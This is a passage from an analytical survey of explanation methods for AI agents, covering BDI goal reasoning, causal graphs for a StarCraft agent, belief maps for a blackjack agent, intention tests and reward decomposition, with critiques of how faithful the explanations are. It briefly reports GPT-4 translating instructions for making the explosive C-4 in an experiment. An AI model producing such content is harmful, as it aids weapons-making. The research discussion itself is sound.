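Winikoff attributes the mixed preferences to contrastive answers that sometimes used a foil people didn't have in mind. The foil for the spatula was flipping the pancake by throwing it. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have wanted to hear that the first side was ready, but the filter had removed that reason. The problem seems even clearer for the drone, which had accepted a request to guide a responder and then flew off to charge. The natural question is why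 it didn't go to the responder, but the contrastive explanation gave the reason it was not already charging and left out the low battery. Four of the six contrastive explanations did not name their foil, so people had to work it out. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

He suggests that full explanations did worse than none because they were too long or complex. This doesn't fit the details very well. Confidence fell significantly for two explanations with four statements each, but not for the two with seven. People also preferred the full explanation in exactly the two cases where it seems to have made them doubt the system. They may instead react badly to being told what they already know, a possibility Winikoff mentions in connection with a study of a health assistant for children. An explanation like "I want to cook pancakes, I want to make pancakes" could well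 have that effect.

The wording may also have contributed, since the full explanation in two drone scenarios mentioned guiding the responder, although the drone was delivering supplies. None of the study's explanations contained a preference, so the study did not test how people respond to valuings.

### Whether higher trust is a good result

Both systems acted sensibly in all six scenarios, so more trust was the right response. But participants had only short written descriptions and no way to check the systems. The study cannot show whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a system that was making a mistake. Trust in the two systems also correlated with general trust in technology (0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone), so the ratings partly reflect attitudes participants already had.

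Shorter answers can hide an agent's mistakes. Suppose the coffee agent wrongly believes that Ann is out. The full answer includes this belief, so anyone who has just seen Ann at her desk can correct it. The shorter answer, about whose card the agent took, is faithful but leaves the belief out. Viewers may well trust that answer more, but in this case they would do so because it hides the error. They could still find the error by asking why the agent didn't go to Ann's office, but they would need a reason to ask.

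A better test would give people a task with a right answer. Winikoff cites a driving study by Daniel Omeiza and others in which contrastive explanations did not improve understanding compared with ordinary answers to why-questions, but did help people work out who was accountable for a collision or near miss. That seems a better reason to use them than a higher trust rating.

### Why this goal and not that one

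People also ask why an agent has one goal and not another. A basic BDI agent can explain little about this, because its goals are either desires or intentions, with no stages in between. The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri divided the process of turning a desire into an intention into four stages. A goal becomes active when a belief motivates it, and pursuable if no belief rules it out. The agent then chooses among conflicting goals, and finally checks that it has the means to carry out the chosen ones. In *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues also formalise an agent with finer-grained reasoning than BDI and generate explanations from it.

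Jasinski uses the four stages to answer contrastive questions about goals. If one goal has advanced further than another, the explanation should include what held the other back. The program uses a log to reconstruct what the agent believed at the time, finds the stage at which the goals diverged, and looks up the rules for that stage.

The example is a robot that mops up liquids and sweeps up solid dirt. Mopping has priority, but after mopping one cell the robot sweeps another, even though there is still liquid on the floor. A viewer asks why its goal is sweeping instead of mopping. The robot can't mop because its battery is at 35 and mopping needs 40, its dirt container is at 85 and has to be below 80, and its mop has just broken. It can still sweep, which needs a charge of only 30 and a container below 90.

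The program produces two answers and could give the viewer either one. The robot had enough battery to sweep but not to mop, or it had enough space in its container to sweep but not to mop. The program leaves out the broken mop because it keeps only the kinds of condition that apply to both goals, and sweeping doesn't involve a mop.

In the log, the robot recharged and emptied its container over the next two steps, which removed both obstacles given in the answers, but it still didn't mop. It rested for a step, replaced the mop once a spare had turned up, and only then cleaned up the liquid. Both answers were true, but someone who responded to them by charging the robot and emptying its container would have been puzzled to see it sit idle, so I would have started with the broken mop.

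The viewer can get that information by asking about mopping alone. Jasinski's answer to why the robot isn't carrying out the goal of mopping lists all three obstacles. It also lists the liquid on the floor, even though the liquid is the reason to mop. The programmer had included the liquid in the rules about obstacles so that they would apply only when there was something to mop. A condition added to make a program run efficiently can therefore end up in an explanation, where it makes no sense. *Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents* (Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla, 2023) develops this one-goal kind of question further.

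Other questions compare different times. The robot didn't replace its mop straight away because there was no spare, and it once put off emptying its container because it had to recharge first. The second answer involves a conflict between two goals, one of which took priority. It probably comes closest to what people want to know when they ask why an agent has one goal instead of another.

These methods are also most likely to be unfaithful when they explain a choice by a preference. Winikoff's rules infer a preference whenever the agent passes over an available option. Jasinski goes further and tells developers whose agent has no defined preferences to declare that it prefers the goals it selects to the rest, even if it selects them at random. "I preferred to sweep" would then be a made-up reason for a random choice, and it would be hard to catch because it always matches what the agent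 did.

An agent that stores its goals may still be unable to explain where they came from. Jasinski compares two short programs for the same cleaning robot. In one, noticing dirt triggers the goal of cleaning, so the program can cite the dirt as the reason for the goal. In the other, the programmer gives the robot the goal at the start. The robot behaves the same way, but nothing in the program records why it has the goal. Jasinski did not test the explanations on people, and the method does not choose among the possible answers or put them into words.

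### Recording what the agent actually did

A goal-plan tree describes what an agent could do, and the same action can occur many times for different reasons. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues) therefore bases explanations on a time-stamped record of what the agent did. It uses AgentSpeak(L), a language for programming BDI agents. In this language, a plan has a trigger, the conditions under which it applies, and a list of steps. The record contains each step the agent took, its beliefs at that moment, and the plans it was following, with the actual objects and places filled in. *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari) also combines plans with a record of the run to answer questions of the form "why X rather than Y?".

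In AgentSpeaX, a why-question about an action names the action and the time, and can also name an alternative, called a foil. If the agent didn't take that action at that time, it should say so. Other agents can ask why-questions too, by sending an AskWhy message.

In the worked example, a cleaning robot picks up some rubbish at step 2. The program's answer includes the beliefs that there was no rubbish at the robot's location at step 1 and that there was some at step 2. The times keep these beliefs from contradicting each other and show that the robot found nothing in one place, moved on and found rubbish in the next. The answer also lists five goals under names such as "ensure_pick_rec", so most people would need it translated before they could use it.

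Winikoff and colleagues are more careful about preferences when they apply the method to Jason, a programming language based on AgentSpeak. Jason checks plans in the order they appear in the program and uses the first one that applies. The method adds a preference to the explanation only if there is separate information about preferences. If the coffee agent worked this way, it might have fetched its own card because the programmer had listed that plan first. In Malle's terms, the order of the plans is part of the causal history, and "I preferred my own card" would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation unless the programmer had chosen the order to express a preference.

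The record also has gaps. The agent's programmers may not have written down everything an action requires or changes, and the method leaves out the corresponding beliefs when they haven't. The method can trace a belief that follows from others by a simple rule, but not one that depends on a longer or more complicated chain. Winikoff and colleagues argue that such gaps make explanations less detailed but never wrong. They are right about each individual statement, but an explanation can still mislead by what it omits, as the broken mop shows.

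Much of this is still a prototype. The researchers translated the robot's run in the worked example into the explainer's format by hand, although they say software can already extract the necessary information. They haven't tested the answers on people. The method also doesn't yet fully cover plans that start when the agent's beliefs change, because a faithful explanation would need to link the new belief to the agent's earlier actions that led to it. Jasinski's robot gets its cleaning goal from such a plan, which starts when it notices dirt.

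## A StarCraft agent that answers from a causal graph

Unlike Jasinski's robot, an agent that learned StarCraft II by reinforcement learning has no hand-written plans, and nothing in its policy is marked as a goal or a reason. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) still got such an agent to answer "why A?" and "why not B?" by adding a second model that describes how the agent's actions change the game.

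### The graph behind the answers

The agent plays a simplified version of StarCraft II with only four actions: building a supply depot, building a barracks, training a marine and attacking. Madumal and colleagues call their second model an action influence model. It builds on the structural causal models of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which consist of variables and equations that calculate each variable's value from the values of others. The action influence model adds an action to each arrow between two variables, and the arrow applies only when the agent takes that action.

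The graph that Madumal and colleagues drew has nine variables. They are the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and army units, the army's health and location, the enemy's location, and the numbers of destroyed units and destroyed buildings. If the agent trains a marine, for example, the size of the army depends on depots and barracks:

$$A_n = F_{A_n.A_m}(S, B)$$

Here $A_n$ is the number of army units, $A_m$ is the action of training one, $S$ is the number of depots and $B$ is the number of barracks. The researchers decide which variables affect which, and the program estimates the function $F$ in each equation using regression (fitting a formula to data). The data come from the agent's training, during which the program saves each state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. A step in which the agent built a depot updates only the equation for building depots. Simple linear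 regression was mostly good enough.

Two variables, destroyed units and destroyed buildings, have no arrows leading out of them and stand for the reward. The reward alone would mean nothing to a viewer, so the program presents these variables as the goal. To explain an action, it starts from the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the end. For building a depot, the chain goes from more depots to a larger army to destroyed units and buildings.

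A complete explanation contains the whole chain, while a minimally complete one contains only the action's immediate effect, the goal, and whatever comes directly before the goal. This would shorten a long chain considerably, but the StarCraft graph is so shallow that the two explanations of the depot are identical. Madumal and colleagues justify keeping the goal by citing the psychologists John McClure and Denis Hilton, who they say found that goals matter most in explaining actions. But the article they cite is subtitled "When preconditions are better explanations than goals", so the finding was probably more qualified.

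### Why the agent did not build barracks

In the worked example, the agent builds a supply depot, and a viewer asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units, with 10 units and 7 buildings destroyed. The program generates a counterfactual case, meant to represent the conditions under which the agent would have chosen barracks, in which the only change is that there are 3 depots. It keeps only the difference between the two cases, 1 depot versus 3, and adds the goal. A template turns this into the answer that it is more desirable to build a supply depot, to have more supply depots, as the goal is to have more destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

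The agent's explanation leaves out the two numbers, which are the most useful part of the comparison. A viewer could learn from them that the agent was two depots short and would have moved on to barracks once it had them. Saying that the agent builds a depot to have more depots is nearly a tautology. The stated goal doesn't explain the choice either, because barracks also lead to a larger army and then to destroyed units and buildings.

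The source of the 3 is also unclear. Madumal and colleagues treat it as the best number of depots at that moment. But their definition of the counterfactual case keeps the current values of variables that come before barracks in the graph and simulates those that come after, and barracks do not affect depots in this graph.

The depot's chain also leaves out a step. The first depot in a match matters partly because it unlocks barracks, but the chain runs straight from depots to army size. This isn't a problem in the example, because the agent already has two barracks. When explaining the opening depot, though, the program would skip the step that a newcomer most needs to hear about. It also couldn't explain why the depot is at the top of the ramp, because no variable in the graph records where a building is.

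### Whether the answers helped people predict the agent

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) surveyed thirteen such methods and found user evaluations for only five, including this one. Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and divided them into four groups of 30. Everyone watched clips from a match between the agent and the game's built-in opponent.

One group received no explanations. Another received statements that an action was likely to increase a relevant variable, a format that Omar Khan, Pascal Poupart and James Black had devised for this type of agent. A third group could ask "why" or "why not" about any action and got a causal answer with the relevant part of the graph. The last group got causal answers from a graph that broke the actions down further.

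Participants then watched eight new ten-second clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned nothing. Madumal and colleagues also rescored the answers with no points for "I don't know", and the last column of the table is based on those scores.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | Predictions correct |
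|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | about 68% |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | about 63% |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | about 56% |
| None | 8.53 | about 53% |

People who only watched the agent scored barely above 8, the score for answering "I don't know" every time. The causal group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the group with relevant variables (p = 0.034). It made a little over one more correct prediction out of eight than the group without explanations. The detailed graph didn't lead to significantly better predictions than either baseline, which suggests that the extra detail was at best no help.

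The stated goal is very unlikely to have made the difference. Every chain in the graph ends at the same two variables, so every answer names the same goal, which cannot help viewers predict whether the agent is about to attack or build a depot. The answers differed in the immediate effect they gave for each action and in the piece of graph shown beside it. The groups differed in both wording and diagrams, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Still, it is better evidence for showing people how actions connect than for telling them the agent's goal.

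On a five-point scale, people rated causal answers 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than relevant-variable explanations for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. Causal answers rated significantly higher than no explanation only for sufficient detail. Relevant-variable explanations rated lower on average than no explanation, as Winikoff's full explanations sometimes did. The causal group predicted the agent better than the other groups did, but did not rate their own understanding of it significantly higher.

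The groups did not differ significantly on any of the four measures of trust, which were confidence in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe people found it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust needs more interaction, "or perhaps our RL agent is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the second explanation is right, the result is a good one, because understanding a mediocre player better gives people no reason to trust it more.

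### Explaining an action by the one it makes possible

The same researchers next studied how people explain such an agent in their own words, in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Thirty people watched StarCraft agents accompanied by causal answers, statements about relevant variables or no explanation. They then watched new clips, predicted the agent's next action and wrote their own explanation of its behaviour. Each person did this eight times, giving 240 explanations in total, which the researchers tagged by the concepts they contained.

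Many explanations pointed to a future action that depended on the present one. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers". In the results, such references were the third most common, after mentions of the agent's actions and of features such as the number of depots, although according to the paper's introduction the explanations "predominantly" referred to future actions.

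The set-up also favoured explanations about the future. Participants wrote each explanation on the same page where they had just predicted the agent's next action, so they were very likely already thinking about what would happen next. Some of the published examples are simply predictions, such as that an army in good health will probably continue to attack. The finding fits with the professional commentators, who often talked about what could happen next, but it doesn't establish that people would explain an agent this way unprompted.

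The psychologist Denis Hilton and others had already described opportunity chains, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm enables someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. In StarCraft, a barracks enables the agent to train marines, and training marines causes the army to grow. Enabling is weaker than causing, since an agent with a barracks still has to choose to train marines.

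The researchers call the future action "distal", and explanations that mention it distal explanations. A distal explanation of why the agent is building a barracks therefore mentions marines that don't exist yet. This reverses the usual meaning of the word. When psychologists explain an accident, the distal cause is the remote one in the past, such as the storm. They might call the depot that came before the barracks a distal cause of the marines.

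### How the new answers work

To find the distal action, the researchers trained a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, on records of the agent's states and actions. Given what the agent has done so far, the network predicts the later action that depends most on the present one. The program includes the predicted action in its explanation only if it appears in the present action's chain in the hand-drawn graph.

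Another change, which matters more for faithfulness, is that the new method trains a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the agent's choices. In the StarCraft example, the tree checks how many army units and barracks there are and then picks one of the four actions. The researchers acknowledge that the equations in their first method model the environment and not the policy. Answers based on those equations explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it, the same problem Artosis had with AlphaStar's pylon.

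Both papers explain why the agent built a depot and not barracks, but they do it differently. The first paper's explanation compares the agent's 1 depot with the 3 that would have been best. The second paper's explanation, for a slightly different situation, gives the point at which the agent's behaviour would change, according to the tree. To find it, the program looks for the smallest change that would flip the tree's choice. The agent has 3 barracks, and the tree would have picked another barracks if there had been 2 or fewer.

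The tree imitates the agent fairly well. In StarCraft, it predicted the agent's next action 97% of the time, compared with 95% for the equations. But the equations stayed below 75% in four of the five other test problems, which included landing a spacecraft and making a robot walk. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), a position paper, lists this low accuracy among the weaknesses of the first method. The tree did better on all six problems, though it was right only 68% of the time for the walking robot.

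The paper compares old and new answers for an agent that trains a marine when a viewer expected barracks.

| Method | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| Causal | Training a marine gives the agent more army units, and the goal is more destroyed units and buildings. |
| Distal | The agent has fewer army units than the optimal number, 18. Training a marine enables an attack, and the goal is more destroyed units and buildings. |

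The distal answer is more informative because it includes how far along the agent is and what it will do with the marines. But the 18 doesn't match the rest of the example, in which the agent has 10 units and would have built barracks with 5. "Optimal" is also the wrong word, because the number comes from a tree that copies the agent. The tree can show where the agent switches from marines to barracks, but not whether that is the best place to switch.

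The mention of an attack has a similar problem. "To enable the action attack" is a forecast that a separate network made from past games, though it sounds like an intention. The forecast may well be right, since an agent that has usually attacked after training marines will probably do so again, but it isn't based on any plan to attack found in the agent itself.

### Where the distal answers helped

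The researchers tested the new answers on 90 people in three scenarios on StarCraft maps. In the adversarial scenario, the agent had to build a base and destroy the enemy's. In the rescue scenario, it had to find a missing unit and fly it home past enemies. In the collaborative scenario, a fissure divided the map between the agent and the participant, who together had to build a series of structures that led to an "elite" unit. Each participant went through all three scenarios, with no explanations in one, causal answers in another and distal answers in the third, and the researchers varied which scenario came with which type. For each scenario, participants answered four questions about what to expect next.

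| Scenario | Correct with no explanation | Correct with causal answers | Correct with distal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper also gives 50% for causal answers in the adversarial scenario.) Distal answers did better than giving no explanation in all three scenarios, but they did significantly better than causal answers only in the collaborative one, where the gap was 31 percentage points. In that scenario, about 40% of ratings for distal answers were the top mark on all four measures of quality, against about 20% for causal answers. The ratings did not differ significantly on any measure in the rescue scenario, and differed significantly only on sufficient detail in the adversarial one.

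The original causal answers also did less well than in the study of 120 people. They improved predictions over no explanation in the adversarial scenario, the one closest to the earlier experiment, although one of the two statistical tests fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). They made no significant difference in the other two scenarios.

The researchers leave open why the collaborative scenario was different, but a likely reason is that they changed the question. In the other scenarios they asked what the agent would do next. Here they asked participants what they would do themselves, and the right answer was the action that best supported the agent. Someone who has to fit in with a partner needs to know the partner's next step, which a distal answer adds. The distal answer may even have nearly revealed the right answer, because the whole task consisted of structures that made further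 structures possible.

Common sense may also have left participants less room to improve in the other scenarios. The researchers note that participants could draw on everyday ideas about fighting and rescuing, and in the rescue scenario they were right 62% of the time without any explanation. Few people have such ideas about which building a partner across a fissure needs next. But the collaborative scenario was also the only one with the new question, so the study can't show whether distal answers help with collaboration or with that particular question. The study also didn't measure trust.

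### A good idea or the agent's reason

The decision tree brought the answers closer to the policy, but the hand-drawn graph still determines what viewers hear. In one example, the tree picks a depot because there are 4 army units and 1 barracks. The program then removes the barracks because they aren't on the depot's chain, so the viewer hears only about the army units and the goal. The researchers regard the removed variable as causally irrelevant to the action. Barracks are indeed not among the effects of building a depot, but their number was one of the two variables the tree used to choose, and a reason for an action doesn't have to be one of its effects. Removing it makes the answer simpler but, if the tree is right about the agent, less faithful.

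The stated goal depends even less on the agent. The program reads it from the end of the graph, where the researchers put the variables that earn reward. An answer built on the reward will name the intended goal whether or not the agent learned to pursue it. If training had gone wrong and produced an agent that hoards marines and attacks only when its base is full, the program would still give destroying units and buildings as the goal of each new marine.

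Someone also has to know the game well enough to draw the graph. Madumal (2020) concedes in *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a summary of his thesis, that this isn't always possible. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) had a program find the arrows from the agent's experience instead. The program draws an arrow from one variable to another only if the first still helps to predict the second once all the other variables are known.

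Yu and colleagues tried this on a StarCraft II exercise in which the agent gets a reward for every marine it produces. The program found that barracks require a depot, a link missing from the hand-drawn graph. But it found no link between the number of workers and the amount of money, although workers bring in money by gathering minerals. They conclude that the agent hadn't built extra workers often enough for the link to show up.

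A hand-drawn graph would mislead here. A person would certainly have included an arrow from workers to money, which would have allowed the answer "it built a worker to increase its income". That answer would have convinced any player and been true of the game, but the agent's experience gave it little opportunity to learn that link. The missing arrow in the learned graph reflects a fact about the agent that an expert's graph would have hidden, though this inference isn't certain, because the program also misses real links when the threshold for drawing an arrow is too strict.

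Yu and colleagues' agent practised partly in games simulated by the same causal model that was later used to explain its actions. Because the model helped shape the policy, its explanations are more likely to be faithful than those from a graph that played no part in training. However, the model only predicts the effects of actions, and the policy that chooses between them is still a separate network.

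In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) later objected that tying a causal graph's arrows to actions tells people little in games with many units. For instance, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base only shows what anyone can already see on the screen. Their program instead uses many recorded games of MicroRTS, a small strategy game, to learn how the numbers of different units affect one another. Experts still have to choose the variables. In one position, the program found that barracks would lead to more ranged units on the agent's side, and that more ranged units would reduce the enemy's heavy units.

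Eight experienced strategy players tried it. They got all eight predictions right with the graph for the current position, and four out of eight with earlier positions and feature-importance scores. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and eight predictions per condition can't support much more. They say the graph should match the policy's behaviour over the recorded games, but they don't claim that it recovers the agent's internal reasoning. A viewer who hears that ranged units are "a promising strategy" is again being told why they would be a good idea.

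Researchers could test the original answers more directly than they have. "It built a depot because it had 1 and not 3" implies that the agent would have built barracks if it had had 3 depots. They could set up that position and see what the agent builds. Both of Madumal's papers instead measure how often the model predicts the agent's next action in ordinary play, where the model can easily be right for the wrong reason. Such checks are easier with some agents because they look ahead before they act. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) showed people the search tree a StarCraft II agent had used to choose its actions, and participants were able to spot wrong predictions in it. An agent without a search tree could at least record the outcomes it came to expect during training, which would be evidence about the agent itself and not only about the game.

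## A blackjack agent that reports the outcomes it expected

When people make a baffling decision, others often ask them what they thought would happen. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) describes a way for agents trained by reward to answer that question. While the agent learns its Q-values, it also keeps a second set of numbers, called a belief map, that shows which future states those Q-values are based on.

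### Keeping a map beside the Q-values

Every action in every state has its own belief map. The map lists how many times the agent expects to reach each combination of state and action in the game, with later visits counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a move the agent is sure to make one step from now has an entry of 0.9, and one it is sure to make two steps from now has an entry of 0.81. Here, "expects" means only that training has left the agent with that estimate.

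The agent updates the map after every step, with almost the same rule that Q-learning uses for Q-values:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha \left( \mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^{*}) - H(s,a) \right)$$

$H(s,a)$ is the whole map for action $a$ in state $s$, and $a^{*}$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, $s'$. The map $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$, which is 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, replaces the reward in the original rule.

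Suppose a robot has to leave a building. It goes forward to a fork, where the left and right doors both lead outside, and either one earns it a reward of 10. Going forward has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 whichever door the robot will use, but the belief map for going forward depends on the door.

| State and action | Reward | Map entry if the robot will go left | Map entry if the robot will go right |
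|---|---|---|---|
| Start, forward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fork, left | 10 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fork, right | 10 | 0 | 0.9 |

Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up the results gives 9 for both maps. Yau and colleagues prove that a belief map multiplied by the rewards always equals the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)_{s',a'} \, R(s',a')$$

The proof requires the map and the Q-values to match at the start of training (setting them all to zero works) and to learn from the same steps at the same rate. If you multiply every term in the map's update by the rewards, you get the Q-value's update. So if the map and the Q-values match before a step, they also match after it.

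They match even early in training, when both are wrong. If the learning rate is 0.5 and the robot has left by the left-hand door once, the Q-value for going forward rises to only 2.25 on its second trip. The map's entry for the left-hand door is then 0.225, which multiplied by 10 is also 2.25. The map therefore reproduces the agent's mistakes, which makes it useful as an explanation.

The agent never uses the map when it acts, but the map breaks down the number that the agent did act on. This makes it much closer to the agent's reason than the hand-drawn StarCraft graph, which described only the game. We can also use the maps to answer contrastive questions, because subtracting one action's map from another's shows which places the agent expected to reach more often with one action than with the other.

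The main practical problem is the size of the map. A game with 1,000 combinations of state and action needs 1,000 Q-values but a million map entries. In larger games a neural network has to estimate both, and the consistency proof doesn't cover that case. When a network learns from one state, its estimates for other states shift too, and nothing guarantees that the map and the Q-values will shift together. Developers can still multiply the map by the rewards and compare the result with the Q-value. A large gap would show that something is wrong, but a match would prove little, since both of the robot's maps match.

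### A player that stops at 7

In blackjack, players draw cards to get as close to 21 as they can, and lose at once if they go over ("go bust"). The dealer shows one card and, after the player stops, must draw until reaching at least 17. Yau and colleagues trained an agent poorly by letting it learn only from a small, fixed store of past play. With 7 in hand and the dealer showing a 5, this agent stops drawing.

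Stopping at 7 is always a mistake. No single card can take 7 over 21, and a total of 7 wins only if the dealer goes bust, in which case any higher total would also win. The belief map shows that the agent made this mistake because it expected to go bust if it drew. Going bust from 7 takes at least two cards, so the stored hands probably included too many in which the player kept drawing.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper, one reviewer asked what a belief map adds to simulating the agent's behaviour forward, which the reviewer called "a pretty easy thing to do". The blackjack hand is a good answer, because the map shows the agent's mistaken expectation and simulation doesn't. If you simulate the game from the agent's own choice, the player stops, the dealer draws, and you never see the bust that the agent was avoiding. If you make the agent draw and play on from there, you see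 what really happens after drawing, which isn't what the agent expected.

The reviewer liked the idea but objected that such cases "can be engineered", and wanted evidence that agents' expectations are also wrong in realistic settings. The same objection appears in the NeurIPS summary of the reviews. When an agent's expectations are accurate, the map and the simulation should agree, and the simulation takes less computation.

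### Whether anyone could recover the map after training

Yau and colleagues also prove that no general method can recover these explanations from an agent after it has been trained in the usual way, so the agent has to collect the information as it learns. Their proof is an example with two routes, much like the robot's. Every Q-value in the building is the same whether the robot prefers the left-hand door or the right-hand one, so nobody can tell from the Q-values which map is correct. A single counterexample is enough to rule out a method that always works, although, as one of the reviewers objected, it shows only that recovery sometimes fails.

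A bigger limitation is that the proof assumes people have nothing but the Q-values. Usually they also have the agent, and can watch which door it takes. If they have a simulator as well, they can find out where each action leads. The expected visits then follow from a formula in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for a quantity that the paper credits to Dayan in 1993:

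$$\Psi^{\pi} = (I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1}, \qquad V^{\pi} = \Psi^{\pi} r_{\pi}$$

$P_{\pi}$ is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy $\pi$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of $\Psi^{\pi}$ is in effect a belief map for one state, and multiplying that row by the rewards $r_{\pi}$ gives the state's value. The formula doesn't depend on how the agent learned its policy.

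Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, did something similar without needing to know the probabilities. Their agent drives a taxi on a small grid and has to pick up a passenger and drop them off before its fuel runs out. One move in ten fails because of traffic. After training the policy, the researchers trained separate predictors on further experience of the game. For any action, these predictors estimate the probability of events such as refuelling at each future step.

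The predictions make it easy to see that the taxi's policy switches strategy between 9 and 10 units of fuel. With 10 units, the taxi will most likely pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and pick up the passenger at about step 18 or later.

Ruggeri and colleagues also calculated the exact probabilities and compared them with the predictions. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, and they conclude that the explanations are reliable. But for actions the taxi didn't choose, the largest error in a predicted probability was between about 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the event. Contrastive explanations rely on the predictions for those actions, so an occasional answer to "why not east?" could be badly wrong.

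Explanations of this kind are possible after training, but they describe what will happen under the policy, which may differ from what the agent expected. The two are probably close for the taxi, whose policy was nearly optimal, but they differ for the blackjack agent. The same method would show that drawing on 7 is safe, and comparing that result with the agent's Q-value would show that the agent had underrated drawing. But many different mistaken expectations could have produced the same low Q-value, so nobody could tell from it that the agent expected to go bust.

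Saved training data could fill that gap. The blackjack agent learned from a fixed store of hands, and anyone who still had those hands could work out what an agent would learn to expect from them. The theorem is therefore correct but narrower than it sounds, because developers do have to save something from training to explain an agent's mistakes, but they could save the data instead of a belief map.

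### Expecting an outcome and intending it

Yau and colleagues say their maps show the agent's intended outcomes, but a map includes everything the agent expects, including outcomes it isn't aiming for. The map for building a supply depot would include later states in which the agent has marines and also states in which an enemy scout has seen the depot.

Keeping only the entries that earn a reward would remove the scout. But if the agent earns a reward only for winning, this filter would also remove the marines and leave only "to win".

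*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a definition of intention that separates aims from side effects. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start a fire if he were sure to get the money without one. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. A belief map for Bob would list both outcomes.

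The definition also covers subgoals. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it were sure to have them anyway. By the same test, an agent that builds a depot to get marines intends to unlock barracks.

Some actions have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep her money if she could get only one of the three. Ward and colleagues therefore consider sets of outcomes. They count every outcome in a set as intended if guaranteeing the whole set would make the alternative just as good, and no smaller set would. Alice also starts to receive the charity's newsletter, but that isn't in the set, so it doesn't count as intended.

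Researchers can apply a version of the test without looking inside the agent, by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues use it to interpret other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to collect a coin that is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When those researchers put the coin in front of an agent trained on such levels, it still headed for the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many different places stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

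A belief map would probably have been misleading about the agent that ignored the coin. In training, the agent always got the coin when it reached the end of the level, so the map would have included the coin, and the coin's reward would have accounted for the Q-value. The map would have correctly shown what the agent expected, but it would have made the coin look like the agent's goal.

The behavioural test can also mislead, because guaranteeing an outcome may change something else that affects the agent's behaviour. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it. It seems more likely that the added sentence made GPT-4 notice what the text was about.

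### Splitting a Q-value by kind of reward

A Q-value can also be split by kind of reward. Many games add up several rewards at each step, such as points for damaging an enemy and penalties for losing a unit, and the agent normally receives only the total. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues give the agent each kind of reward separately and have it learn a Q-value for each. These add up to the ordinary Q-value, which the agent still uses to choose its actions.

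To explain why the agent chose one action over another, their program subtracts one set of Q-values from the other and shows the differences as bars. If there are many bars, it picks the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose, as before, that building a depot has a Q-value of 0.62 and training another worker has 0.58, and that the difference of 0.04 has four parts.

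| Kind of reward | Depot compared with worker | In the short explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying enemy units | +0.10 | Yes |
| Destroying enemy buildings | +0.05 | Yes |
| Avoiding losses | +0.01 | No |
| Gathering minerals | −0.12 | Yes |

The advantage from destroying units doesn't outweigh the disadvantage of 0.12, but the advantages from destroying units and buildings together do, so the program can leave out the advantage from avoiding losses. The explanation also includes the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all of the chosen advantages necessary, which here is the lost minerals. The viewer learns that the agent accepted a lower income because it expected to destroy more units and buildings.

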